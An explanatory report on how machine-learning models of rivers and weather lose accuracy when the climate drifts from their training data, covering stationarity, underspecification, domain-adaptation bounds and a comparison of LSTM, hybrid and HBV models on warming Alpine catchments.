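# Generalization failure when the deployment world drifts away from training data

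## Learned models in a changing world: the basic ideas

A machine learning model learns from past data, and it can lose accuracy when the world no longer resembles that data. For example, *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (Landsberg and Barnes, 2025) compared the output of two AI weather models with the northern winters of 2020 to 2025 and found that the forecast land temperatures looked more like those of 15 to 20 years earlier. This kind of error is easy to miss because a winter from the recent past is still realistic.

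Generalization failure occurs when a model that performs well on data like its training data performs worse on different data. Rivers and the atmosphere are good places to study it because their records span decades and physics offers an independent way to judge whether a model's predictions are sensible.

### Training, deployment and the assumption that joins them

This report concerns supervised learning, in which a developer collects pairs of inputs X and outcomes Y. For a river model, X might be a year of daily rainfall and temperature over a catchment (the land that drains to one point on a river), plus data on its soil and slopes. Y is the flow measured by a gauge at that point. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the average error over the collected pairs is small. In deployment, the parameters usually stay fixed, and the model receives inputs whose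 outcomes nobody knows yet.

The two stages are linked by the assumption that X and Y come from a single fixed distribution, which making predictions does not change. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) attributes this assumption to the prevailing methods. The training distribution is the range and mixture of situations in the data a model learned from, and a distribution shift is any difference between that and the situations in which the model is used. The mixture matters as well as the range, because a record that includes a few very hot days can still be a poor guide to a decade full of them.

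Probability theory gives a way to say what has shifted. The joint distribution of inputs and outcomes splits into two factors:

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)$$

P(X) is how often each input occurs, and P(Y|X) is how often each outcome occurs for a given input. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that estimates what students know, classifies shifts by which of the two changes.

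An input shift (also called covariate shift) is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. In *Hybrid models generalize better to warmer climate conditions*, Bohl, Wood and colleagues (2026) assembled records for 918 catchments in and around the Alps. The median catchment was 1.4 °C warmer in 2000–2023 than in 1960–1990 and got less snowfall. Snow melts and water runs downhill as before, but mild winters are more common.

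A conditional shift (also called concept drift) is a change in P(Y|X). If a growing town paves over fields upstream, the same storm on the same wet ground sends more water to the gauge than before. This is perhaps the harder kind of shift to adapt to, as *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* notes, because P(Y|X) is what a supervised model estimates.

The line between them depends partly on what the developer includes in X. A model might receive only today's weather. After a winter with little snow, a warm April day produces less meltwater than the same day would have in 1970, so the relation between the model's input and the flow has changed. If the model also receives the weather of the whole preceding winter, the same event is an input shift, because X now includes the low snowfall. Climate change usually brings some of both.

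An input shift can raise a model's average error by making rare inputs common. Training weights errors by how often their inputs occur, so a large error on a rare input adds little to the training loss and may go uncorrected. If a model had captured P(Y|X) exactly for every possible X, a new P(X) would only change how often each correct answer came up.

Extrapolation is prediction for inputs, or combinations of inputs, that the training data do not cover. For example, a record may contain both deep snow and weeks of warm, heavy rain, but never the two together. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) points out that the usual definitions of a shift in P(Y|X) break down where training and deployment inputs do not overlap. The data do not determine the relation between X and Y there, so they cannot show whether it has changed. The model still produces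 a prediction, which depends on how its design and training lead it to extrapolate.

### Why the climate does not hold still

Water engineers relied on a version of the fixed-distribution assumption long before machine learning. They sized dams and flood defences from past flows, assuming that a river fluctuates within fixed limits. This assumption is called stationarity. A random process is stationary if the joint probability distribution of its states is the same at all times, and nonstationary otherwise.

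In 2008 the hydrologist P. C. D. Milly and his co-authors declared that "stationarity is dead" and should no longer be the default assumption in water planning. *On Critiques of "Stationarity is Dead"* (Milly, Betancourt and colleagues, 2015) later set out the physical reasoning in reply to critics. Warming turns some snowfall into rain and shrinks the water stored in snowpacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which affects how hard it rains, and evaporation from soil and plants changes too. Shifts in atmospheric circulation also move rain and sunshine from one region to another. Hydrologists already had tools for working out the effects of dams and deforestation one river basin at a time, often with experience from other basins, but they have no comparable experience from another planet to help them with global warming.

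The main objection, which Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2015) make in *Negligent killing of scientific concepts*, is about the meaning of stationarity. They argue that it is a property of models and never of the world, which is always changing. Suppose a river's flow is the sum of a slowly changing part and a random part. If the slow part follows a known function of time, the model is nonstationary. If the slow part changes unpredictably, the modeller should treat it as random too, and the model may then be stationary even though the flow visibly changes. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014) had already warned, in *Modeling and mitigating natural hazards*, that using nonstationary models unnecessarily can weaken predictions.

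Milly and colleagues concede that a nonstationary model has more parameters to estimate and so more estimation error, and that a stationary process with long memory can drift for decades in a way that looks like a trend. But they argue that missing a real trend is now the more worrying mistake, because thermodynamics gives a reason to expect a trend even where noise still hides it, and because a water system built today will be in use for decades while the trend grows. They also point out that their critics' fallback, keeping a stationary model but widening its uncertainty for the future, already lets the distribution change over time. They seem to be right about this, which makes the remaining disagreement smaller than the papers' titles suggest.

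The debate over whether flood statistics can assume stationarity continues. *A generalized design flood estimation framework under stationary and non-stationary scenarios* (2025) calls it "ever-ongoing" and offers a method meant to work under either view. *Doing flood frequency hydrology in a non-stationary climate* (2026), a European Geosciences Union blog post, assumes that climate change undermines stationarity.

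Much of this dispute makes little difference to someone training a model. Thirty years of data can misrepresent the next thirty because of a warming trend or a slow natural swing within a stationary process, and either one produces a distribution shift. But if a trend has a known physical cause, modelers have some warning of its direction.

The atmosphere's shift is also measurable. *No Epoch Like the Present* (Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) uses monthly data from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. It divides 1979–2025 into five intervals and compares each later one with 1979–1988 on four variables at once, including temperature and precipitation. Its main measure, energy distance, is how much farther apart two randomly chosen states are when they come from different periods than when they come from the same one. The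 statistical evidence for a difference was stronger for later intervals, and two other distance measures showed the same trend. The significance test shuffles months between periods as if they were interchangeable. Because one warm month tends to follow another, the p-values probably overstate the certainty. The steady growth of the difference is better evidence than any single p-value.

### The models

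A process-based river model consists of equations for stores of water and the flows between them. HBV, a widely used Swedish design from the 1970s, treats snow, soil moisture and groundwater as buckets that fill and drain, and no water appears or vanishes. The version that Bohl and colleagues ran has 14 adjustable parameters, which hydrologists normally tune to one catchment at a time using its own flow record. Process-based models are the traditional tool for estimating how climate change will affect rivers, but they are hard to apply in the many catchments that have no gauge, because there is no flow record to tune them to.

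An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a neural network that carries an internal memory forward from day to day. This memory makes it suitable for rivers, since flow in May can depend on snow that fell in December. It learns how weather relates to flow from data, and does so best when trained on hundreds of catchments together. It contains no equations for snow or soil and no requirement that water be conserved. Hydrologists use LSTMs because they are accurate, including in catchments with no gauge.

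In a hybrid model, a neural network supplies some parts or parameters of a process-based model. In the one that Bohl and colleagues tested, an LSTM receives the weather and the catchment's characteristics and sets the parameters for 16 parallel copies of the process-based model HBV. Two of those parameters can change every day. The HBV equations then track the water, so it still balances, and a hydrologist can inspect the simulated snowpack. The hybrid is meant to combine the network's accuracy with the physical consistency of the equations.

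Weather and climate researchers usually use the term emulator for a learned model that imitates a physical simulation, or the observed atmosphere, with far less computation. One family of emulators maps the drivers of climate change, such as greenhouse gas emissions, directly to a result like a given year's average temperature pattern. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues describe these emulators as learning statistical trends more than how the atmosphere works.

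Models in the other family take the current state of the atmosphere, predict its state a short time later, and then use that prediction as the next input. The two models in the opening example, NVIDIA's FourCastNet and Huawei's Pangu-Weather, do this in six-hour steps to forecast days ahead. ACE2, the Ai2 Climate Emulator, uses the same step length for runs of up to about a century and takes the carbon dioxide level as an additional input. A century is roughly 146,000 steps, over which small errors can build up.

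The main argument for emulators is that they need less computing time than physical climate models. Physical models need so much that it limits which questions researchers can pursue, and a useful projection requires an ensemble, meaning many runs with slightly different starting points or assumptions. Landsberg and Barnes note that learned weather models can also match or beat physical ones on forecast skill. These are good reasons to use learned models, but most of them rest on performance in conditions close to the training data.

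### Scoring a river model

Hydrologists usually sum up a river model's accuracy with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, or NSE. Knoben, Freer and Woods (2019), in *Inherent benchmark or not?*, give it as

$$\mathrm{NSE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \left(Q_{\mathrm{sim}}(t) - Q_{\mathrm{obs}}(t)\right)^2}{\sum_t \left(Q_{\mathrm{obs}}(t) - \overline{Q}_{\mathrm{obs}}\right)^2}$$

where Q_sim is the simulated flow, Q_obs the observed flow, and the bar marks the average of the observations. A perfect simulation scores 1. A model no better than always predicting the average flow scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

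Suppose a gauge records 2, 4, 10, 6 and 3 cubic metres per second over five days, and a model predicts 3, 4, 7, 6 and 3. The observed average is 5, and the squared distances from it add up to 9 + 1 + 25 + 1 + 4 = 40. The model's squared errors add up to 1 + 0 + 9 + 0 + 0 = 10, so the NSE is 1 − 10/40 = 0.75. Nine tenths of the squared error comes from the flood peak on the third day, which is typical because squaring gives large errors more weight.

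Bohl and colleagues tested the models in catchments whose flow data they had withheld from training. They report a median NSE for 1960–1990 of 0.79 for the LSTM, 0.71 for the hybrid and 0.56 for HBV. HBV's median rose to 0.66 when they tuned it to each catchment's own record.

The denominator makes NSE scores hard to compare when the world changes. In a calm week when the gauge records 4, 5, 6, 5 and 5, the squared distances from the average add up to only 2, so a model with the same total squared error of 10 scores −4. *The divide and measure nonconformity* (Klotz, Gauch and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model scores higher on a whole record (0.80) than on either of its two parts (0.77 and 0.75). If warming flattens the spring flood of a snow-fed river, NSE can fall with no increase in the model's errors. A drop in NSE between a cold period and a warm one is therefore a reason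 to check the errors directly before blaming the model.

The Kling–Gupta efficiency, or KGE, combines three comparisons between simulated and observed flow: how closely the two rise and fall together, whether they vary by the same amount, and whether their averages match. Each comparison has an ideal value of 1, and KGE is 1 minus the distance between the three actual values and the point where all three equal 1. The five-day example above scores about 0.56, mainly because the model flattened the peak and varied too little. Knoben and colleagues show that always predicting the average flow gives a KGE of about −0.41 and an NSE of 0, and that no fixed rule converts one score into the other.

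Hydrologists disagree about whether to keep using either score. Williams (2025) proposes replacing both because they mix up a model's accuracy with the river's variability, and Clark, Knoben and colleagues (2026) accept in *Comment on Williams (2025)* that this concern is valid. KGE can at least be separated into components, and if a model begins to underestimate average flow, the error will appear in the third.

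### Silent failure and the source of a shift

Some failures are obvious. A stepping emulator can become unstable, with its errors compounding until the simulated atmosphere is plainly impossible, and whoever is running it will stop. A silent failure is a wrong output that looks plausible and comes with no warning from the model or its monitoring. The mild cold bias of the AI weather models is close to a pure example. On any single day, an error of a fraction of a degree is hard to distinguish from ordinary forecast errors, so it took several winters of comparison with observations to establish the bias. A projection of the 2050s can't be checked this way because there are no observations yet.

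The source of a shift also matters. An outside shift would happen whether or not anyone used the model. For example, the Alps warm at the same rate with or without an LSTM predicting their rivers. A self-caused shift results from using the model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a traffic service that predicts a clear road, sends drivers onto it and so fills it up. A video site that displays a clip prominently because it predicts a visitor will like it makes the click more likely and its own prediction more accurate. Performative prediction, the theory of models whose deployment changes the distribution they are judged on, is named after such cases. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, stress that the two sources often act together in practice, with seasons, markets and policies changing a model's future data alongside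 the model's own decisions.

A flood forecast can change the river flow it predicts, for example if it leads a dam operator to release water early. Bohl and colleagues kept most such cases out of their data by selecting near-natural catchments, where reservoirs can hold less than a tenth of a year's flow. Their records therefore allow a clean test of shift from outside causes, but contain almost no evidence about shift caused by the forecasts themselves.

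## Why accuracy on past data does not settle behaviour outside it

Developers usually test a trained model on a random sample of the same records it was trained on, held out from training. A good score on that sample is strong evidence that the model will do well on new data from the same distribution. It is much weaker evidence about how the model will do on other data, because two models can agree on every past input and still disagree on future ones.

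### Inputs that move together

Suppose a model has to predict how much water a catchment loses to evaporation each day. It receives the temperature T and the energy R available from sunlight, on scales that make the two numbers equal on every day in the record. The true loss is equal to R and does not depend on T. The developer fits

$$\hat{L} = aT + bR$$

Because T = R in the record, the prediction is (a + b)R, and any pair of weights with a + b = 1 fits perfectly. Testing on held-back days from the same record can't distinguish between these models either, since T = R on those days too.

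If every day is warmer by 4 and R stays the same, the true loss does not change, but the prediction changes by 4a. The model with a = 0 is still perfect, and the one with a = 1 is wrong by 4.

The training rule and the starting weights determine which of them the developer gets. A common rule is to choose the smallest weights (the lowest a² + b²), which gives a = b = 0.5 and an error of 2 after warming. Gradient descent, the usual step-by-step method of reducing the error, ends at the same point if both weights start at zero, because identical inputs produce identical adjustments. If a starts at 0.8 and b at zero, they stay 0.8 apart, so training ends at a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, and the error after warming is 3.6.

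This argument applies only if the inputs move together in the historical record and separate later. Wi and Steinschneider (2024), in *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections*, give reasons to expect both in rivers. Temperature, sunlight and the air's demand for water rise and fall together over the seasons, so formulas that estimate this demand from temperature alone work well enough on historical data. Climate projections show a consistent rise in temperature but smaller or less certain changes in the other drivers of demand, so the formulas overestimate the drying. Hydrologists wrote these formulas by hand, so the problem is older than neural networks, but the LSTM that Wi and Steinschneider tested under warming had it too. Learned climate models have a similar problem with ocean temperature and carbon dioxide.

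The least realistic assumption in the example is that T and R are exactly equal. Suppose instead that they typically differ by 0.1. The model with a = 0.5 now makes typical errors of 0.05 on past data, so a long enough record with perfect measurements would push a towards zero. But measurement errors in rainfall and river flow can easily hide an improvement of 0.05, and a training method that favours small weights may give up that improvement to keep the weights small. After warming, the model's error is still about 2, forty times its typical error on past data.

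The argument also applies only if the model has no information beyond the data. A developer who knows that evaporation depends on energy can build that relationship into the model. Removing temperature from the inputs would not work for a real river, because the model needs it to distinguish snow from rain.

### Many models with the same score

The two-input model is a small case of underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that score about equally well on held-back data from the training distribution. They distinguish this from cases where a bad model scores better on the past data than a good one. For example, one skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions, and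 ignoring the ink would have lowered its test score. When training is underspecified, a model that will keep working after a shift may score as well as any other, but nothing in the procedure favours it.

D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic. In the standard model, each infected person passes the disease on at a rate β per day and stays infectious for D days on average. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and early case counts can be used to estimate only that difference. β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 per day, so the early curves are the same. Yet at the peak of the epidemic, about 30% of the population is infected in the first case and under 5% in the second. The data were generated from the same equations that were fitted, so the failure can't come from a wrong model of the disease, which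 shows that process-based models can fail in this way too.

Hydrologists call this problem equifinality. In *HydroTuring*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted two simple river models to the same synthetic flow record. One conserved water and scored an NSE of 0.97. The other lost 15% of its water to a sink that never appeared in its outputs, but still scored 0.93, far above the 0.75 that a widely cited guideline rates as very good. The second score is slightly lower, but few hydrologists would reject a model for it.

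D'Amour and colleagues trained a neural network for classifying images, ResNet-50, fifty times, changing only the random seed, which controls arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. All fifty models classified about 75.9% of ordinary test images correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a model's accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict how it ranked on the pixelated ones. On brightened images, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points, so the spread depends on the kind of shift.

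Average accuracy on the pixelated images also fell to 19.7%. That drop is many times larger than the differences between seeds, so most of it was common to all fifty models. Underspecification explains the differences between the models but not this shared drop.

Later work has found the same pattern in newer systems. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech-recognition model six times from the same starting weights, using a different random seed each time. On held-out speech like the training data, the six error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a different collection of recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the seed that did best on the familiar speech did worst. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to estimate how much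 more evidence is needed, given such variation, to claim that one medical-imaging model beats another.

Retraining with several seeds is therefore an easy way to expose some of the ambiguity, but it can't prove that none is left. In the two-input example, every run that starts from zero ends at a = b = 0.5, so the runs agree with each other and are all wrong by 2 after warming.

### A bound on the error after a shift

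Learning theory offers a guarantee of sorts. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider models that sort inputs into two classes, and ask how often a model trained on a "source" distribution can err on a "target" distribution. If sampling error is left aside, their answer for any model h in a class H is

$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}d(S,T) + \lambda$$

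The first term on the right is the model's source error. The second, ½d, measures divergence. Any two models in H disagree at some rate on source inputs and at some rate on target inputs, and ½d is the largest gap between those two rates over all pairs of models. The joint-error term λ is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single model in H achieves.

To prove the bound, let h* be the model that achieves λ. On the target, h's error rate is at most h*'s error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on the target exceeds their disagreement rate on the source by at most ½d. On the source, they can only disagree where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

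A developer can measure the source error on held-back data. Estimating the divergence requires only inputs, and Ben-David and colleagues approximate it by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. (Their estimate is a lower bound, but a strict guarantee would need an upper bound, which is computationally intractable for the models they use.) But λ includes the target error of h*, which nobody can measure without target outcomes to compare with the predictions. Ben-David and colleagues note that someone with enough target outcomes to estimate λ well would not need to adapt a source model.

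In their experiments on product reviews, Ben-David and colleagues treat λ as negligible. They argue that one good classifier should work for every product, because positive words are positive in a review of a book or a frying pan. This assumption is sensible, but it relies on knowledge about language that the bound can't provide. For rivers, the corresponding assumption is that one model could describe a catchment both before and after warming. Physics supports this much better than it supports the assumption that one model could describe a catchment before and after a town paves it over. If the paving leaves the weather unchanged, the model's inputs have the same distribution as before, so the divergence is zero and the new error enters entirely through λ.

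Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) show in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that λ can be large even under a pure input shift, where P(Y|X) is unchanged. Their counterexample puts closely spaced points on a line, with outcomes alternating between 1 and 0. The training data contain only the points with outcome 0, and deployment contains only the points in between, with outcome 1. One fixed rule gives the outcome everywhere, so this is an input shift. The two sets of inputs are so finely interleaved that the divergence is tiny. The only models allowed are thresholds, which predict 1 to the left of some point and 0 to its right. Each set has a threshold that fits it perfectly, but no threshold is good on both, so λ is close to 1 and the trained model gets nearly every new case wrong. They also prove more generally that, without outcomes from deployment, no algorithm can guarantee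 success when P(Y|X) is unchanged and either the divergence or λ is small.

The counterexample is extreme, because real rivers don't alternate between flood and drought with each small change in the weather. But ruling it out requires assuming the relation is smooth, and that assumption also has to come from outside the bound.

The earlier model with correlated inputs fails for a different reason. If we measure error by the average absolute difference and allow every model with a between 0 and 1 and b = 1 − a, then λ is 0, because a = 0 is right both before and after warming. All the models agree on past data, but a = 0 and a = 1 differ by 4 after warming, so the divergence term is 4. The bound is therefore 4, and the actual error of the small-weight model is 2. The risk appears in the divergence term, which a developer can examine without any future outcomes.

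*(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) builds on this possibility by searching for a rival model that agrees with the trained model on source data and disagrees with it as much as possible on the target. In the two-input example, the worst rivals to a = 0.5 disagree with it by 2, which equals its error. The error bound assumes that the true outcomes disagree with the trained model no more than the worst rival found does. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows that the same source data and new inputs can be consistent with two different error rates, depending on whether the frequency of inputs or the frequency of outcomes has shifted.

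### Is every prediction an extrapolation?

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that models can't be said to interpolate well and extrapolate badly under the usual geometric definition of those terms. By that definition, a model interpolates when a new input lies inside the convex hull of the training inputs, the smallest convex shape that contains them all, and extrapolates otherwise. In two dimensions, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

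In high dimensions, almost no new points fall inside the convex hull of the training data. If points are spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only when the sample exceeds roughly 2^(d/2)/d points, which is about 11 trillion at d = 100. Balestriero and colleagues also tested images from ImageNet, a large photo collection, using the internal features of a trained network. With ten randomly chosen features, 90% of test images lay inside the hull of the training images. With thirty, only 1% did, and the network has 512. These test images were not deliberately shifted from the training data, and networks classify such images well, so being outside the hull is a poor predictor of failure.

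The same applies to models of rivers. In *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) trained an LSTM that receives 365 days of five weather variables and 22 catchment properties, or 1,847 numbers for each prediction. The model almost certainly extrapolates by the hull definition, even in an ordinary week. Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by counting. If six conditions, such as rainfall and soil moisture, each have ten levels, there are a million combinations, and a 40-year daily record can cover at most 1.5% of them. This count overstates the problem, since many combinations never occur in nature and a model can apply a smooth relation learned from one combination to neighbouring ones.

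The objection rules out the hull as a test, but the distance and direction of new inputs from the training data can still be considered. *Over-parameterization* (2022) agrees that test images fall outside the hull but describes the extent of extrapolation as "significant yet limited". *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) discusses trusting a learned model within an enlarged hull, since the plain hull may be too conservative. Baste and colleagues concede that extrapolation is hard to define in many dimensions, and then focus on rainfall, a variable that matters for floods, by giving the model values at or beyond the edge of the record.

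Direction can matter even when each input separately looks normal. If a + b = 1, the two-input model can be rewritten as

$$\hat{L} = R + a(T-R)$$

Suppose T and R ranged from 0 to 30 in the record and were always equal. A day with T = 24 and R = 20 would pass a range check on each input. But T − R is now 4 instead of 0, and the model multiplies this difference by a weight that could not be tested on the record. A useful claim of extrapolation therefore identifies the quantity that has left its past range and gives a reason to think the outcome, or the model's prediction, depends on it.

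### Letting warm places stand in for a warmer future

Training a model on hundreds of catchments exposes it to many climates, so climate change may not require it to extrapolate much. A cool basin that warms may come to resemble one that is already warm, which lets the model interpolate between places instead of extrapolating in time. Wi and Steinschneider present this argument before testing its limits. They also cite evidence that LSTMs trained only on river flow develop internal memories that track independent measurements of soil moisture and snowpack, which suggests that these networks can learn something about the processes involved. But in their earlier work, an LSTM trained on 15 Californian catchments often wrongly predicted more annual flow when they raised only the temperature. An LSTM trained on 531 catchments across the United States made this error less often.

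The two-input example shows when this can work. If we add a second region where T is always 4 higher than R, the model's error there is 4a, so only a = 0 fits the training data from both regions. If the second region is instead warmer and sunnier by the same amount, T still equals R, so a is as uncertain as before, even though the training data cover a wider range of temperatures.

Unfortunately, warm places tend to be like the second kind of region. A basin at a lower latitude usually gets more sunlight as well as higher temperatures, whereas warming a northern basin doesn't change how much sunlight it gets. Wi and Steinschneider describe the link between temperature and evaporative demand as geographically pervasive, and in their warming test even the 531-catchment LSTM predicted an unrealistic 25% loss of flow. The argument from places is probably stronger for snow, because a slightly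 warmer valley nearby can show what happens when winter precipitation falls as rain and sunlight is nearly the same.

More data of the same kind may not help. When Ginjala and colleagues increased their training data from 100 to 460 hours of clean speech, the random seed had a larger effect on the accuracy gaps between groups of speakers. The effect shrank, but did not disappear, when they expanded to 960 hours with more varied recordings. They tried to separate the effect of variety from that of volume, but the results were inconclusive. Baste and colleagues likewise found that a larger and more diverse set of catchments can reduce their LSTM's problems with extreme rain but doesn't guarantee better extrapolation.

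Seasons can also stand in for a future climate. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues trained up to 200 small networks to estimate monthly precipitation, once on cool seasons with a test on warm ones, and once on 1979–1988 with a test on 2019–2025. In three of four regions, they found that networks with lower errors across seasons also tended to have lower errors across decades. They attribute the unreliable result in the fourth to a climate shift too weak to separate the networks. The seasonal test can therefore help in choosing between models, but the correlation does not show that the best network is accurate enough for a climate warmer than any in the test.

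## River models tested on warmer, drier or more extreme records

Hydrologists routinely fit a model to one part of a river record and score it on another, which is called a split-sample test. In the stricter differential split-sample test, the two parts must also differ in climate. A record that spans several decades already contains some climate change, so hydrologists can train a model on the cooler part and test it on the warmer part. If they want to predict flow in droughts, they would train on wet years and test on dry ones.

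Klemeš (1986), in *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models*, arranged tests of river models in a hierarchy, with harder tests for harder tasks. A model that fills gaps in one river's record needs to pass only the routine test. A model for rivers without gauges should also pass a test on other catchments, and a model for such rivers in a changed climate should pass a test that changes the place and the climate together. He considered even complete success in these tests necessary but not sufficient for trusting a model.

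### Training on cold decades, testing on warm ones

Bohl and colleagues applied the hardest kind of test to Alpine catchments, training models on 1960–1990 and testing them on 2000–2023, and also on the five warmest years of that later period in each catchment. In the median catchment, the later period was 1.4 °C warmer than the training period, and its five warmest years were 2.0 °C warmer. They divided the 918 catchments into five groups and predicted each group with models trained on the other four, so no model was trained on flow data from the catchments on which it was scored.

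The three models turn weather into flow in different ways. HBV, the process-based model, starts each day with snow. Precipitation on a cold day goes into a snow bucket, and on a day with temperature T above a threshold T₀ the bucket loses

$$M = C\,(T - T_0)$$

If C is 3 mm per degree, a day 4 °C above the threshold melts 12 mm. Rain and meltwater then reach the soil. In the standard form of HBV, the share of this water that passes through to the groundwater buckets is (S/S_max)^β, where S is the water in the soil and S_max is the most the soil can hold. When the soil is half full, half the water passes through if β = 1, but only an eighth does if β = 3. The rest stays in the soil, where evaporation can remove it. The groundwater buckets release water in proportion to what they hold, and a last step spreads that flow over the following days.

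To run HBV in a catchment without a gauge, Bohl and colleagues borrowed parameters from the ten most similar catchments, ran the model with each set and averaged the results. They call this the regional HBV. They also ran an in-sample HBV, tuned to each catchment's own flow record from 1960 to 1990.

The LSTM replaces the buckets with 256 memory cells. Each cell updates its content c once a day:

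$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t$$

Here f is the fraction of yesterday's content that the cell keeps, and i × g is what it adds. The network computes all three from the day's weather, the catchment's properties and its own previous output. A cell could imitate a snow bucket by adding content on cold wet days and lowering f during a thaw. But the network is trained only to predict flow, so nothing guarantees that any cell works like this or that it would respond correctly to a mild winter.

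In the hybrid, an LSTM sets the parameters of 16 copies of HBV, and the model averages their flows. Only two of these parameters, the exponent β and a factor that controls evaporation, can change every day. During training, the error in the final flow passes back through HBV's equations to the LSTM, which learns useful parameters without examples of correct ones.

The table gives the median scores that Bohl and colleagues list in their appendix, a few of which differ by about 0.01 from the scores in their main text. Each cell shows NSE first and KGE second.

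| Model | 1960–1990 | 2000–2023 | Five warmest years |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.79 / 0.76 | 0.75 / 0.71 | 0.74 / 0.69 |
| Hybrid | 0.71 / 0.72 | 0.71 / 0.70 | 0.68 / 0.69 |
| HBV, regional | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.54 / 0.58 | 0.53 / 0.56 |
| HBV, in-sample | 0.67 / 0.75 | 0.63 / 0.69 | 0.61 / 0.68 |

The LSTM has the best NSE in every period, but it loses more accuracy than the hybrid or the regional HBV as the climate warms. Its lead over the hybrid on KGE shrinks from 0.04 to zero. Bohl and colleagues also calculated the change within each catchment from the cold period to the warm one, and the median drop in KGE was 0.05 for the LSTM and 0.02 for both the hybrid and the regional HBV. The LSTM's drop differed significantly from the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other.

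The components of KGE show that the LSTM underestimated both average flow and its variability, and by more in the warm period than in the cold one. Its ratio of simulated to observed average flow fell from 0.99 in the cold period to 0.94 in the warm one, and the same ratio for variability fell from 0.92 to 0.85. On the days with the highest 1% of flows, its underestimate grew from 8% to 14%, while the hybrid's grew from 12% to 13%.

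### Observed and simulated changes in flow

Reservoir planners need to know how much the flow will change, and a model can simulate daily flow well while getting this change wrong. Bohl and colleagues found that observed mean flow across the region was 4.6% lower in the warm period than in the cold one, and 9.4% lower in the five warmest years. The LSTM overestimated both reductions, simulating 8.5% and 12.6%. It also overestimated the reductions in high flows, simulating 7.0% and 13.4% when the observed reductions were 3.6% and 9.7%.

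This error would be expected from a model that learned to use temperature as a proxy for the energy that drives evaporation, like the two-input model with too much weight on T. The records can't confirm that explanation, because the two periods differed in many ways besides temperature. But they show that a well-trained LSTM can exaggerate drying in real rivers after less than 2 °C of warming.

Bohl and colleagues say in their abstract that both the hybrid and HBV agreed well with the observed changes. This seems somewhat generous for the hybrid's mean flow. In the warm period the hybrid simulated a reduction of 7.6%, and in the typical catchment its fall was 3.0 percentage points too large, nearly as much as the LSTM's 3.8. The regional HBV was only 0.2 points off. In the five warmest years, however, the hybrid was off by 0.2 points, while HBV simulated a fall that was 2.0 points too small.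 For low flows in those years, the LSTM matched the observed change best.

### What the comparison can't separate

Warming is only one possible reason for scores to fall between 1960–1990 and 2000–2023. The networks were tested on unfamiliar catchments in both periods, but for the earlier period they had trained on neighbouring rivers in the same years. If the weather data for 1975 contain a regional error, a network can learn to correct for it in one valley and apply the correction in the next. It can't do this for 2015, because it trained on no rivers from that year. Some of the LSTM's loss might therefore have appeared even if the climate had stayed the same. The hybrid's smaller loss doesn't rule this out, even though it trained on the same neighbours, because its equations leave it less freedom to learn such corrections. Withholding some years within 1960–1990 from training would help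 to measure how much scores fall on unseen years without the later warming.

The in-sample HBV's KGE fell by 0.05 in the typical catchment, as much as the LSTM's. But Bohl and colleagues tuned the HBV on the same cold-period data used to score it, which probably inflates that score and therefore the measured drop. The comparison still matters because hydrologists typically use a model tuned this way for climate impact studies. In the warm period, the LSTM scored 0.75 on NSE and the in-sample HBV 0.63, even though the LSTM had never trained on those rivers. The LSTM's degradation therefore gives hydrologists little reason to prefer the in-sample HBV.

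Bohl and colleagues define generalizability by a model's change in accuracy, so an inaccurate model can score well. A model that always predicted the average flow of the current period would have a KGE of about −0.41 in every period, and by this definition would generalize perfectly. The regional HBV is much more accurate than that, but it may be stable partly because it had little accuracy to lose.

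The hybrid had its own advantage over the regional HBV, which had to keep its cold-period parameters. Bohl and colleagues ran the hybrid separately on the two periods, so its network could use the warm period's weather to choose new values for the supposedly fixed parameters. It used no warm-period flow data, and a hydrologist could do the same with projected weather. The result therefore supports using a network to adapt the equations to the climate, but it is weaker evidence about whether one set of equations holds in both periods.

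Much of the hybrid's accuracy advantage over HBV may come from averaging many copies of the model. Xia (2026), in *From hydrological laws to catchment models*, cites results from US catchments in which 16 copies of HBV with fixed parameters reached an NSE of 0.71, compared with 0.63 for a single copy. Letting the parameters vary daily added only about 0.02.

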